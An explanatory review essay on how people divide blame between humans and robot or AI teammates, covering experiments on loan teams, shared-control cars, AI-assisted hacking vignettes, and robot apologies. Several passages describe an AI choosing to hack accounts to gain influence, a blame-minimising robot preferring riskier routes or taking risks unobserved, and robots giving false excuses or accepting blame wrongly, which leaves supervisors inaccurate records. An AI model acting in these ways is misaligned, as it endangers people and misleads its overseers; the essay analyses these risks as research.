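Suppose the robot fetches the tray of 8 mm bolts by mistake, the worker fits them without looking at them, and the finished part fails inspection. A supervisor writing up the incident could blame her, the robot or both. Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge a machine by itself. A robot teammate shares its task with a person, so people can also excuse one by blaming the other.

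Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan gave 164 people stories in which a human and a robot failed at a joint task at work. Some stories emphasised the human's role in the failure, some the robot's and some the surroundings'. Participants then divided the blame among the three. According to the abstract in NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, people generally blamed the human most, then the robot, then the surroundings. They blamed a robot described as non-autonomous almost as little as the surroundings, and one described as autonomous almost as much as the human.

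NC State makes a stronger claim in its own summary, that people "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous. According to the abstract, which is the safer guide, people still blamed the human slightly more than the robot. In the stories, as the summary describes them, the non-autonomous robot had a human operator, while the autonomous one had a human who only monitored it. The human's job changed along with the robot's independence, so people may have shifted blame to the autonomous robot partly because the human had less to do with the accident.

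Gillan wonders whether employers will want robots that can take the blame for errors, since this could make it harder to hold human employees accountable. The 2021 prediction, by contrast, is that companies will welcome the chance to offload responsibility. An employer might want to blame the robot when a customer complains but still blame the worker in her performance review.

Autonomy does not always increase blame. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) contrasts Furlough's result with an experiment in which people held a partner more responsible when it seemed to have less agency, whether the partner was a human, a computer or a robot. Agency here means the capacity to regulate one's own actions and reasoning, which differs from freedom to act without orders. People may see a partner that seems incapable as the team's weakest member, even if it only did what it was told.

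### Two reasons to expect people to blame the machine

Two biases long known to psychologists should make people quick to blame a machine teammate. *Self-serving bias* is the tendency to take credit for successes and deny responsibility for failures. The *fundamental attribution error*, also called correspondence bias, is the tendency to explain people's actions by their traits and overlook their situation. Suppose the robot brought the wrong tray because the label was smudged. Self-serving bias would lead the worker to forget that she should have checked the bolts, and the fundamental attribution error would lead her to call the robot unreliable instead of blaming the label.

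There is some evidence that people show self-serving bias with machine partners. In *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, Hsiung, León and colleagues describe a computer game from 2014 in which a player and a software agent steered a ball around obstacles together. Players blamed the agent when they lost and took the credit when they won. Jia and colleagues also drew on this bias for their treasure hunt.

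Hsiung and colleagues got a different result in their own experiment, which built on an earlier study of blame by Kim and Hinds (2006) and added an unexpected event. Fifty-five people each had to carry a weighted box along a fixed path with a human partner, keeping it balanced, and some of them met a surprise on the way. Those who met no surprise tended to blame themselves for a poor result, although the researchers had expected people to blame their partners. Those who did meet one showed no clear preference for blaming themselves, their partner or the event. People who feel the box tip in their own hands may find it hard to believe that their partner was the problem. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that self-serving bias is universal, but it doesn't measure how people treat robots, because all the partners were human.

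Hsiung and colleagues describe observations of hospital nurses working around an autonomous delivery robot. When the robot behaved inexplicably, the nurses blamed co-workers for disturbing it. They apparently trusted the robot more than each other, whereas the fundamental attribution error predicts that they would have blamed the robot's own character.

### Taking more responsibility beside an AI

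*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 1,801 participants, whose results run against both biases. In the first, 302 people imagined assessing loan applications at a bank with a teammate, which was an AI system for half of them and a human colleague for the other half. The bank later received complaints about discrimination, and an internal audit found that the team had made the mistake. The story did not indicate which of the two had made it.

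Participants divided responsibility by moving a slider between themselves and their teammate. Those with an AI teammate accepted more responsibility, giving themselves an average of 47.8 points out of 100, compared with 40.8 for those with a human teammate (p = .036). The average of 40.8 looks like ordinary self-serving bias. With an AI teammate, this bias was smaller, and the split could not be distinguished from an even one.

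The effect was larger in the other three experiments, which used three slider questions instead of one. In the second, 602 people judged a team they were not part of. Employee 1 worked with either an AI or Employee 2, and the team had either falsified clients' financial information or put the wrong file numbers on their applications. Participants gave Employee 1 more blame when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person, by about 13 points for the falsification (64.6 against 51.4) and 11 for the filing error (65.0 against 53.8). The seriousness of the error made no detectable difference.

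The third experiment put 296 participants back in the team themselves, and they took 58.9 points beside an AI and 48.5 beside a colleague. The fourth compared the two points of view directly, with 601 people. Those who read about an employee called Jo gave Jo 64.1 points with an AI and 55.1 with a colleague, while those who imagined being in Jo's place gave themselves 55.6 and 45.3. People were easier on themselves than on Jo, as self-serving bias predicts, but the AI raised the human's share by a similar amount in both cases. Across the experiments the increase ranged from 7 to 13 points. (The summary table in the article gives 14 for the largest one, but the averages in the text and the overall effect both fit 13.)

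Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split the blame evenly, because the stories gave no reason to blame either party. This is debatable, since a loan officer can question a decision or refer it to someone senior, and a bank employs her partly to do that. Participants may have assumed that she could overrule the software. Many of the Microsoft employees surveyed in 2026 similarly insisted that accountability for AI's work had to stay with humans.

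The slider also measures something narrower than blame. People used it to indicate which party was "more responsible for the outcome", which could mean being at fault, having caused the outcome or having to answer for it. It records only how people divide responsibility, not how much they assign in total. Suppose a supervisor rates the worker's fault for the wrong bolts at 80 out of 100 and the robot's at 50. The worker's share of the total is 62%. If he then lowers the robot's rating to 30, her share rises to 73%, although he blames her as much as before. The loan experiments might therefore show that people blamed the AI less, not that they blamed the human more.

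People also disagreed more about blame when one employee was an AI, which the averages don't show. When both employees were human, most answers stayed fairly close to the middle of the slider. When one was an AI, the answers were about twice as spread out (a standard deviation of 22.7 against 10.8 in the falsification story). Some people must have given the human nearly all the blame while others put more on the AI.

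### Free to choose, or able to think?

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their results with *perceived autonomy*, the extent to which people think an agent chose its action free of orders, design limits and supervision. If people see the AI as following instructions within set limits, the human looks like the only team member who could have decided differently.

To test this, the second experiment asked participants to move six more sliders showing which team member had more autonomy. The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into a part that passes through some third factor and a part that does not:

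total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Having an AI partner raised the human's autonomy score by 17.6 points (*a*), and each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 more points of responsibility (*b*). Multiplying the two gives about 5.3 points, a little under half of the total effect of 12.2. The remaining 6.8 points came from something other than autonomy.

The fourth experiment also tested whether mind perception explained how people divided responsibility. Participants rated how well their teammate could tell right from wrong, understand other people's feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI scored about 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the human colleague scored 4.6 to 5.0. But these ratings did not predict how people divided responsibility once the researchers controlled for the type of teammate (p = .168). The third experiment had tested whether people took responsibility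 because working with an AI threatened their sense of self-worth. It found no sign of this, and people who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

Autonomy is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the analysis suggests. The researchers did not vary how autonomous the AI was. They asked about autonomy after participants had divided responsibility, so people may have adjusted their view of the AI's freedom to fit the answer they had just given. The autonomy and responsibility sliders also ran between the same two team members, so a tendency to push sliders towards the human would have produced a link between the two ratings. The questions about mind were less open to this problem because they used a different scale and concerned only the teammate.

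No participant rated both autonomy and mind, so the experiments didn't directly compare the two explanations. Kneer and Stuart found that people blamed a robot more when it could understand more. But their robots differed widely in ability, while everyone in the loan experiments who had an AI partner read about much the same "Artificial Intelligence system". Mind perception may do much to explain why people blame a capable robot more than a crude one, even if it doesn't explain why they treat an AI differently from a human colleague.

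All four experiments used imagined loan cases, in which nobody could lose a job or money. The researchers posted their data but did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The four results point in the same direction, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiments all used versions of one story, and nobody knows whether a loan officer facing a real audit would be as generous.

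### Two drivers in one car

In the loan stories, nobody knew who had made the mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and co-authors, 2020) made the errors explicit. Participants read about a car with a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who monitored and could override the primary driver. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian.

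In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian, and people blamed the secondary driver. In the first study, making the error added about 64 points out of 100 to a driver's rating, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers.

In other stories, the primary driver held a course that would kill the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to correct it, so both were at fault. In each of the first two studies, people blamed the human in these stories about 17 points more than the machine, largely because they blamed the machine less when a human was in the car. A machine in the primary role received 68 points of blame when the secondary driver was also a machine, but 57 when the secondary driver was human, although the primary machine did the same thing in both cases. This supports the suspicion that people in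 the loan experiments were excusing the AI.

The difference was much smaller in some later versions, falling to 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The 2.6-point gap is statistically clear (p = .003) but small on a 100-point scale. In the first two studies, the researchers had averaged ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver caused the death, and had counted blame for the car and blame for its manufacturer as the same thing. The smaller gap may therefore reflect the change in questions as well as the more realistic story.

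Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine each acted independently, without supervision. The settings included automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and the researchers detected no difference in this effect between humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans. This result agrees well with the stories in which only one driver erred.

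In other driving studies, people blamed the machine more than the human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite work by Franklin and colleagues (2021) with this result, and Joo-Wha Hong found much the same. The studies may disagree because in some, people compare a self-driving car with a human driver in another car, while in others they judge a human and a machine that share one car. When the machine drives alone, there is no human driver to take some of the blame. Differences in the accidents could also matter.

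### Following orders and choosing the means

If autonomy explains how people divide blame, changing a machine's autonomy should change its share. Carro and Lagnado tested this with a story in which a user and an AI system together cause people to lose money from their bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the AI to hack the accounts. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking. In a third, the AI decides that it wants more influence over society and hacks the accounts to pay for it. About 54 people read each version and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily.

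When the user ordered the hacking, people blamed the user far more than the AI (87 against 47). When the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more (74 against 50). Autonomy explains only part of this reversal, because the user was a criminal in the first version and fairly innocent in the second. The rise in the AI's blame from 47 to 74 is more informative, because the AI carried out the same hack both times. When the AI also chose the goal, its blame was about the same (73). People seem to have cared whether the AI chose the harmful method, but not how much freedom it had beyond that.

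Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received about 87 points of blame, 40 more than an AI that did so on a human's orders. A human who chose to hack received 94, compared with 74 for an AI that chose to. People blamed the AI less than the human for the same act, as Stuart and Kneer found for the robot on the potato farm.

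This seems to conflict with the missile-strike studies, in which Malle and his co-authors suggested that orders excuse a human pilot but not a machine. But a pilot's commanders have the authority to approve a strike, which gives the pilot a reason to obey. An AI has no authority to order a bank robbery, so its order gives the human no such reason. When the AI is the one obeying, people may excuse it because they think it could hardly have refused, not because they think it had a good reason to obey.

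How people divide blame also depends on who else is in the story. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered people's ratings of the user, but their ratings of the AI stayed largely the same. These comparisons, like those with the swapped roles, are between separate experiments, and participants in the later experiments were on average about eight years older. The results still suggest that studies using stories with only two characters may overestimate how much people blame each one.

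People outside the team can also be blamed. Stedtler and Leventi argue that robots in roles associated with particular social groups, such as voice assistants with female voices, may reinforce expectations about who should fix errors. People from disadvantaged groups might then be blamed for failing to step in. Their argument is mainly philosophical, and they call for research to test it. Most of these experiments leave out this possibility, since participants given only two names to choose from cannot blame, for example, a cleaner who failed to free a stuck robot.

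### Why the results differ

The table sets out what the main experiments compared.

| Source | Design | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC State | 164 people divided blame for failures at work among a human, a robot and the surroundings | An autonomous robot and a non-autonomous one | People blamed the autonomous robot almost as much as the human, and the other almost as little as the surroundings |
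| Nyilasy and colleagues | 1,801 people in four experiments divided responsibility for a loan team's unexplained mistake | A human with an AI teammate and a human with a human teammate | The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher beside an AI |
| Awad and Levine | Five studies of a fatal crash in a car with shared control | The human and the machine in the same car | People blamed whichever driver erred; if both did, the human received 3 to 17 points more |
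| Meier and colleagues | 628 people in three studies judged a human and a machine acting independently | An agent that broke a norm and one that didn't | People blamed the norm-breaker more, with no detected difference between human and machine |
| Carro and Lagnado | Five studies of a bank hack by a user and an AI | The user and the AI, with different amounts of freedom for the AI | People blamed the user more for ordering the hack, and the AI more for choosing it |

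Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. The averages in the first loan experiment fit both "people blame themselves more when they work with AI" and "people hold AI slightly more responsible than themselves", because the first compares two teams and the second compares two members of one team. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan instead compared two kinds of robot. People can blame an autonomous robot more than a remote-controlled one and still blame it less than they would a human colleague.

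Blame also depends on how much people know about the cause. When a story makes clear that only one party did wrong, people mostly blame that party, whether it is a human or a machine. When both erred, or when nobody knows who did, people rely on assumptions about who was in charge, and these usually count against the human. If the robot's log shows that it ignored a clear label, the supervisor will probably fault the robot. If there is no log, he is more likely to decide that the worker should have checked.

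Supervision is the hardest factor to assess, because it can increase or reduce the blame a person receives. People may excuse a human who only monitors a robot because she did not act, or blame her for failing to intervene when that was her only job. Furlough's participants seem to have leaned towards excusing the monitor. In the first two driving studies, people blamed the human more than the machine even when the human was only the secondary driver, but the story said explicitly that the human could have swerved and didn't. People may therefore excuse a monitor only if nobody points to a moment when she could have stopped the robot.

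This explanation fits results that were already known, and those results came from studies that used different stories and questions. A proper test would use one story and vary who erred, how clear the evidence was and who supervised whom. Participants would also rate blame for the human and the machine on separate scales, to show whether blame moved from one to the other or only fell for one of them.

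### Teams that really share a task

Almost all of these participants were judging events in a story. The laboratory studies in which people share a task with a machine are small, but they suggest that blame also depends on factors that a short story tends to leave out.

A robot's rank may affect how people divide blame. Some researchers have speculated that people will share responsibility more readily with a robot in a position of authority, and *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, an early experiment on robots as work partners, set out to examine this idea. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 31 people played a simple air-traffic control game with artificial teammates that differed in rank and in how human they seemed. People accepted more of the blame for the team's failures when the teammate was human-like and low in rank. For example, a worker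 might feel partly responsible for a mistake by her robot assistant, but not for one by a robot that gives her orders. With so few players, the result is tentative but worth following up.

Group loyalty could also affect how people blame a robot. People tend to judge a badly behaved member of their own group more harshly than a similar outsider, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. The paper *The black sheep effect* tested for this in teams of one person and two small humanoid robots, one from the person's own group and one from another. It measured how favourably people rated a cold and incompetent robot, but not whether they blamed it.

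People can divide blame within a single machine. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*, gave one robot two voices, Ping and Pong. For some participants, Ping ran the head and wheeled base while Pong ran the arm. For others, the two shared the whole body. When the robot dropped a block during a sorting task, eight of the 12 people in the first group blamed Pong alone, while eight of the 12 in the second blamed both (p = .04 for the overall difference). A second task, in which the robot swept the participant's blocks off the table, showed a similar but non-significant pattern (p = .29). The researchers think the difference may not have been significant because that accident involved the base as well as the arm.

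Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could assign the jobs most likely to go wrong to a minor character within the robot, so that people keep trusting the rest of it. This might make the robot easier to work with, but it would also let a company direct blame towards a character it invented. That is probably a more literal way of offloading responsibility than Stuart and Kneer meant.

Delayed feedback makes it harder to blame the right party. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), players commanded five aircraft in a naval battle with advice from two AI systems, one for attack and one for defence. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected what they could do next. After a bad result, the 26 players included in the analysis often could not tell which decisions had caused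 it. They tended to blame one of the two advisers and then change parts of their strategy that had little to do with the failure.

Parakh and Feigh based this conclusion largely on what players did in the next game. A player who stops following the defence adviser may be blaming it or just trying something new. But the difficulty they describe does arise in warehouses, where an 8 mm bolt in the wrong place might not cause trouble for months. By then the supervisor may know only that the robot delivered the bolts and the worker fitted them, which puts the supervisor in roughly the same position as the people who read about the loan team.

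## What a robot can do with blame: learn from it and answer it

A robot can learn more from a blaming remark than from a low score, and Stuart and Kneer expect such remarks to help machines learn. In their preprint, they mention RARE, a system in which an AI models how its human teammates think so it can adapt to them. They also describe the hope that AI will eventually recognise blame, tell fair blame from unfair, and justify its decisions in reply.

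That hope depends on people as much as on robots. People would have to blame robots in ways that tend to improve the robots' behaviour, which means blaming them more for worse behaviour. The robot would have to work out which of its actions it was being blamed for and whether the blame was fair.

### Blame as a lesson

People often punish one another for bad luck, a pattern philosophers call *moral luck*. In 2014 a teenager drove through a pile of leaves and killed two children who were hiding in it. The psychologist Fiery Cushman described the case to people online, and 94% said the driver deserved prison, according to the magazine Nautilus. When the story had no children in it, 85% said she deserved no punishment for doing the same thing.

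Cushman thinks people punish accidents because punishment can teach. In a talk that The Hindu covered, he said that when a child breaks a teacup, a parent has a "teachable moment" to convey what matters. Martin and Cushman reasoned in *To Punish or to Leave* (2015) that if punishment works as a lesson, outcomes should affect it more than they affect the decision to switch partners, which isn't meant to teach anyone.

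They tested this with 117 students in a dice game. One player, the roller, divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The selfish die gave the roller all the money two times in three and otherwise split it evenly. The fair die had the opposite odds, so a roller could choose it and still end up with everything. Some of the other players could then raise or lower the roller's winnings by up to $2. The rest could either play another round with the same roller or switch to a new one.

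Of the 31 players who could add or subtract money, 14 took account of which die the roller had chosen, and 14 took account of how the money was split. Of the 31 who could switch, 24 took account of the choice of die and only 8 took account of the split.

This fits the idea that punishment serves to teach, but it doesn't show that people consciously punish in order to teach. Martin and Cushman think the conscious motive is largely retribution, and that evolution shaped this motive because retribution tends to improve other people's behaviour. In their game, punishing a roller who chose the fair die couldn't teach anything useful, because that roller had already made the most generous choice available. They concede that it might even lead to less generosity afterwards.

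A robot could still learn the right thing from blame based on results, as long as it has many chances. Suppose players deduct $1 every time the roller takes all the money, whichever die produced that result. The roller then loses an average of 67 cents a roll with the selfish die and 33 cents with the fair die. Luck would slow the robot's learning, but over many rolls the deductions would teach it to choose the fair die.

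People may not bother to teach a machine they think cannot change. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, found that people punished accidental harm less when whoever caused it had no control over their behaviour. It also found that victims and onlookers punish for different reasons: victims benefit if the offender improves, while onlookers punish partly because others might punish them for doing nothing. Participants in vignette studies are onlookers with nothing at stake, so their blame may be a poor guide to how people would blame a robot they work with.

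Some blame also expresses anger. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* studied a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can gain by betraying the other. Players punished a partner's betrayal less when they could also tell the partner how they felt, though they still punished a good deal. Expressing the feeling privately did not have this effect, so players apparently wanted the partner to know. An engineer could put separate buttons for annoyance and mistakes on the parts robot's screen, which might keep some of the anger out of the scores.

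### When harm lowers the blame

People usually blame other people more when the results are worse. Nobes et al. (2023) found that this happens mainly because people consider someone more negligent when an accident turns out badly. Under the inverse outcome effect, people would blame robots less when the results are worse, and Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot trained on such blame might learn to prefer riskier actions.

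Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. If an action has probability *p* of causing harm, then

average blame = *p* × blame after harm + (1 − *p*) × blame after no harm

Suppose people give a knowingly reckless robot 4 points of blame when someone gets hurt and 5 when nobody does. (These numbers are illustrative.) A reckless act with a 10% chance of harm gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9 points on average. One with a 90% chance gets 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1. A robot that tries to minimise blame would choose the more dangerous act.

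But if the robot can also do something safe that draws only 1 point, it will prefer that to either. The inverse outcome effect therefore matters most when every option carries some risk, or when the robot has something to gain from taking one. Suppose its engineers also reward it for fast deliveries, and it subtracts the average blame from that reward:

| Route | Reward for speed | Average blame | Reward minus blame |
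|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and safe | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast, 10% chance of harm | 6 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Fast, 90% chance of harm | 6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The robot now picks the most dangerous route. If the engineers made blame count double, the safe route would score highest, at 0 against −3.8 and −2.2 for the two fast routes. The robot would still rank the fast routes in the wrong order, which would matter whenever something blocked the safe one.

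These sums assume that people notice every reckless act, as readers of the fertiliser story could. In a warehouse, reckless acts that cause no harm often go unseen. If people noticed only half of them, those acts would draw an average of 2.5 points instead of 5. The 10% route would then draw 2.65 points and the 90% route 3.85, so the robot would learn to prefer the less dangerous route after all. With the scores used here, people would have to notice more than 80% of the harmless reckless acts before the inverse outcome effect led the robot to prefer the more dangerous route.

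A robot that minimises blame can also do so by taking risks where nobody is looking. This separate problem would remain even if the inverse outcome effect were a fluke, which it may be, since Kneer and Stuart did not find it in their next study.

### Why people might blame a robot less after harm

If the effect is real, engineers need to know why it happens. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a responsible human. They suggest in the published abstract that people are implicitly aware of the danger of letting that human "off the moral hook".

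Other studies give little support to the explanation that harm makes people search for a responsible human. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) examined how people judge someone who delegates a task to a machine or to another person. When the task went well, the choice did not affect people's judgment. When it went badly, they judged the delegator less harshly if a machine had failed than if a person had. If they had been searching for a responsible human, they should have judged someone who delegated to a machine more harshly.

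In Carro and Lagnado's first study, people judged the AI more severely than its user on every measure, including how well each could foresee the outcome (67.9 for the AI, 38.1 for the user). But the user had done something fairly innocent, so people looking for a human to blame would have found little fault.

People may also blame the wrong human. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how it was calculated.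 Every case involved harm and the instructions forced people to move the blame, so the study cannot test the inverse outcome effect. But it suggests that blame taken off a machine won't reliably go to the company that deployed it.

Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people would rather teach a human after real harm is hard to reconcile with the idea of a teachable moment. A bad accident should make the lesson more urgent, so a robot that can learn should receive more blame after harm, not less. To avoid this conclusion, Stuart and Kneer have to assume that people see a human as the "real" cause, so their explanation depends partly on people searching for a responsible human.

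Participants blamed robots even when no harm occurred. The researchers point out that this is hard to reconcile with their other suggestion, that people look for a human to make an example of because punishing one robot does not deter others. If that were the reason, people should have little reason to blame robots when no harm occurs either.

After reproducing the effect with a larger sample, researchers could distinguish between these explanations by retelling the fertiliser story with a farm manager who approved the robot's plan, and having participants rate the manager and the robot separately. In one version, the manager has already accepted responsibility, so nobody needs to look for a culprit. In another, the robot changes its behaviour when people complain, so teaching it makes sense. In a third, every robot the company owns learns from what happens to this one, so it can serve as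 an example. If one of these changes stopped harm from lowering the robot's blame, that would support the corresponding explanation. A version in which the manager has since died would also help, because people could still hold him responsible but could not teach him anything.

### Judging the decision before the outcome

Engineers don't have to wait for that experiment. They could ask people to judge the robot's decision before anyone knows how it turned out, which would remove any effect of the outcome, ordinary or inverse. Reducing Suffering's ethics essay *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* defends judging actions this way, even for people who ultimately care only about results. It argues that praise and blame should encourage people to weigh risks properly in future, not reward them for winning a lottery.

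Asking people to disregard the outcome when they judge a robot's decision is unlikely to work. According to Stedtler and Leventi, people who know how something ended cannot ignore it, and they overestimate how predictable it was. The parts robot could instead show its planned route and estimated risk before setting off, and the worker could approve or object. If that interrupted her too often, a supervisor could later review a small sample of trips, seeing only what the robot knew at the time.

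A bad estimate can still mislead a reviewer who never sees outcomes. If the robot puts the chance of hitting someone's trolley at one in ten, the route may look acceptable. If it then hits a trolley on five of the next ten trips, the estimate was probably wrong. Similarly, Nobes et al. discuss how people who blame someone more after a bad result may sometimes be responding rationally to new information rather than showing a bias. The robot could use outcomes to correct its estimates of risk, and people's judgements to learn which risks they will accept.

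The dice game suggests another approach: asking the worker whether she wants to keep working with this robot. Players' decisions about whether to stay with a partner depended much less on luck than their punishments did. However, the game didn't involve robots, and a worker might want to stop working with one because it is noisy. Her answer would also be too general to show the robot what to change.

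### Telling fair blame from unfair

The robot still has to interpret what people say to it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people routinely interpret the punishment they receive.

What people learn also depends on what they think of the punisher. MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) describes a computational model in which observers draw conclusions about both the act and the authority that punished it. If a penalty seems too harsh, they may decide that the authority wants something other than justice. *What people learn from punishment*, which sets out the model, suggests extending it to distinguish victims from bystanders and to compare punishment with reprimands.

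A robot could reason in much the same way. If one worker blames it for every delivery and her colleagues rarely complain about the same routes, her blame is probably better evidence about her than about its driving. But she might be the only one who has noticed a real fault, and a robot that dismissed her blame as unfair would fail to learn from it. Its supervisor should therefore be able to see which complaints it has discounted and why.

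### What the robot says back

Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp's *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation* describes blame between people as an invitation to communicate that gives both sides a chance to explain themselves and repair the relationship. Experiments on how machines should take part in such exchanges have mostly compared machines that blame themselves with machines that blame their human partner.

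van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021), in *I think you are doing a bad job!*, had 60 university students play a game with Pepper, the humanoid robot. Each student and Pepper took turns counting objects in pictures, and then saw that their team had come sixth. The screen also showed which of them had scored lower, although the researchers had fixed the results in advance. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". For half the students the screen supported what Pepper said, and for the other half it contradicted it.

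Students rated Pepper as more trustworthy (p = .005) and much friendlier (p < .001) when it blamed itself, and they were more willing to work with it again (p = .012). They did not rate its performance as significantly more reliable. In a later round, they judged whether each of five pictures contained more black or more white, and Pepper disagreed with them on four. Students who had heard it blame itself seemed somewhat more inclined to adopt its answers, but this could have been chance (p = .068).

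Blaming itself may not have helped Pepper. The experiment had no group in which Pepper blamed nobody, so blaming students may have lowered its ratings while blaming itself left them unchanged. The students' reactions suggest this. Almost all of those Pepper blamed were indignant, while most of those who heard it blame itself ignored the remark and a few felt sorry for it.

Whether Pepper assigned blame correctly made no significant difference to trust, friendliness or willingness to work with it again. van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest that people may like a robot more when it wrongly blames itself, though for friendliness this rests on a result that just missed significance (p = .056). They think a false accusation may have seemed funny in a game played for a chance to win a €10 gift card. The finding is still a warning to anyone who trains robots on users' ratings, because a robot that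 accepted blame for everything would probably score well but would leave its supervisor with an inaccurate record of what went wrong.

Buchholz and colleagues ran a similar test with Sam, a virtual character on a screen. Thirty-six people each played one round of a puzzle like Tetris with Sam, aiming for a place in the top ten. None could succeed, because the researchers had fixed the list and programmed Sam to keep choosing an awkward block. Sam blamed half the players and looked angry. It told the others it was "somehow responsible", explained that it had caught a virus and couldn't concentrate, apologised, and promised it wouldn't happen again.

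Players who heard the apology rated Sam more trustworthy than the players it had blamed did (3.8 against 2.6 on a five-point scale) and were keener to play with it again (4.0 against 2.3). Both groups thought it about equally competent. In a game with real decisions about sharing, the players who heard the apology gave Sam an average of 3.5 of their four coins and the blamed players gave 2.5, but that difference was not statistically significant.

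Sam's words had less effect on whom players held responsible. About half said that they and Sam were equally responsible, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. People may therefore like a robot after a failure and still blame it. Some of the players Sam accused also said its comments had demotivated them and contributed to the loss, so a robot that blames its partner can give the partner a new reason to blame it.

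Two earlier studies, *Critic, Compatriot, or Chump?* by Groom and colleagues (2010) and one by Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014), compared robots that blamed themselves, the person or the whole team. According to Buchholz and colleagues, people liked the self-blaming robot best and thought the robot that blamed them was less competent. Buchholz and colleagues also report that all three kinds of blame lowered trust, with no significant difference between them, perhaps because a robot that keeps apologising seems unreliable. But van der Hoorn and colleagues cite the 2014 study as evidence that people trust a robot more when it admits its mistakes.

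Denial has had mixed results. Some students accused Robovie of lying when it would not admit its miscount. Yet van der Hoorn and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment in which people empathised more with a game-playing robot when it refused to admit losing. People may find such denial endearing in a game but infuriating when the robot is keeping someone's money.

Blame is hardest for a robot to answer when the robot is not at fault. Suppose the worker blames the parts robot for a tray that the night shift mislabelled. If the robot apologises, she may be satisfied, but nobody will correct the other trays. If it blames her colleagues, she may resent it. The students disliked it when Pepper blamed them, even when the screen showed that the robot was correct, and van der Hoorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which explaining such criticism didn't make it more acceptable.

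The robot could instead report what happened without accusing anyone, for example by saying "the label read 6 mm when I scanned it, so other trays from last night may be wrong too". Neither experiment tested a reply like this. However, 12% of Sam's players asked for something similar. They wanted to discuss strategy or hear suggestions and positive comments as well as criticism.

### Apologies and the trust they restore

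Sam's apology combined regret, an explanation, an admission of fault, a promise to improve and an excuse. No group of players heard Sam blame itself without apologising, so the experiment can't show which part people responded to.

Researchers call recovering trust after a failure *trust repair*. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues had people play a game like a first-person shooter with a robotic teammate, which failed to detect an approaching enemy. The robot's apology varied in whether it expressed regret and whether it explained the failure. It rebuilt trust most effectively when it did both.

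Sam's excuse was based on research on people. Buchholz and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that people regained more trust by accepting full responsibility after a failure of competence, but by placing some of the blame elsewhere after a failure of integrity, such as dishonesty. Players in an earlier trial had not thought Sam incompetent, so Buchholz and colleagues treated its failure as one of integrity and gave it the virus as an excuse.

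The distinction between failures of competence and failures of integrity may not transfer well to robots. Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, analysed 743 observations from an online experiment and found that people did not separate the two quite as the theory assumes, and that the theory only partly explained how much they trusted the robot afterwards. For example, a worker who would consider a colleague dishonest for hiding an error may see a robot that does the same as badly programmed.

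Even if excuses worked on people, that would be a poor reason to build them into robots. Sam had no virus, and its promise not to repeat the failure was empty because nothing in its program had changed. Players still rated Sam well. The experiments measure an apology's success by how much people trust or like the machine afterwards, so a convincing false apology counts as a success.

A better measure for the parts robot would be whether the worker's trust matches how often it is right. If it brings the wrong tray one time in five and a warm apology persuades her to stop checking, more wrong bolts will end up in finished parts. Researchers could test this by having a robot apologise and then either improve or keep making the same mistakes. They would count how often people checked its work and see whether those with the unimproved robot went back to checking every tray.

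## Whether a machine can deserve blame, and who bears it otherwise

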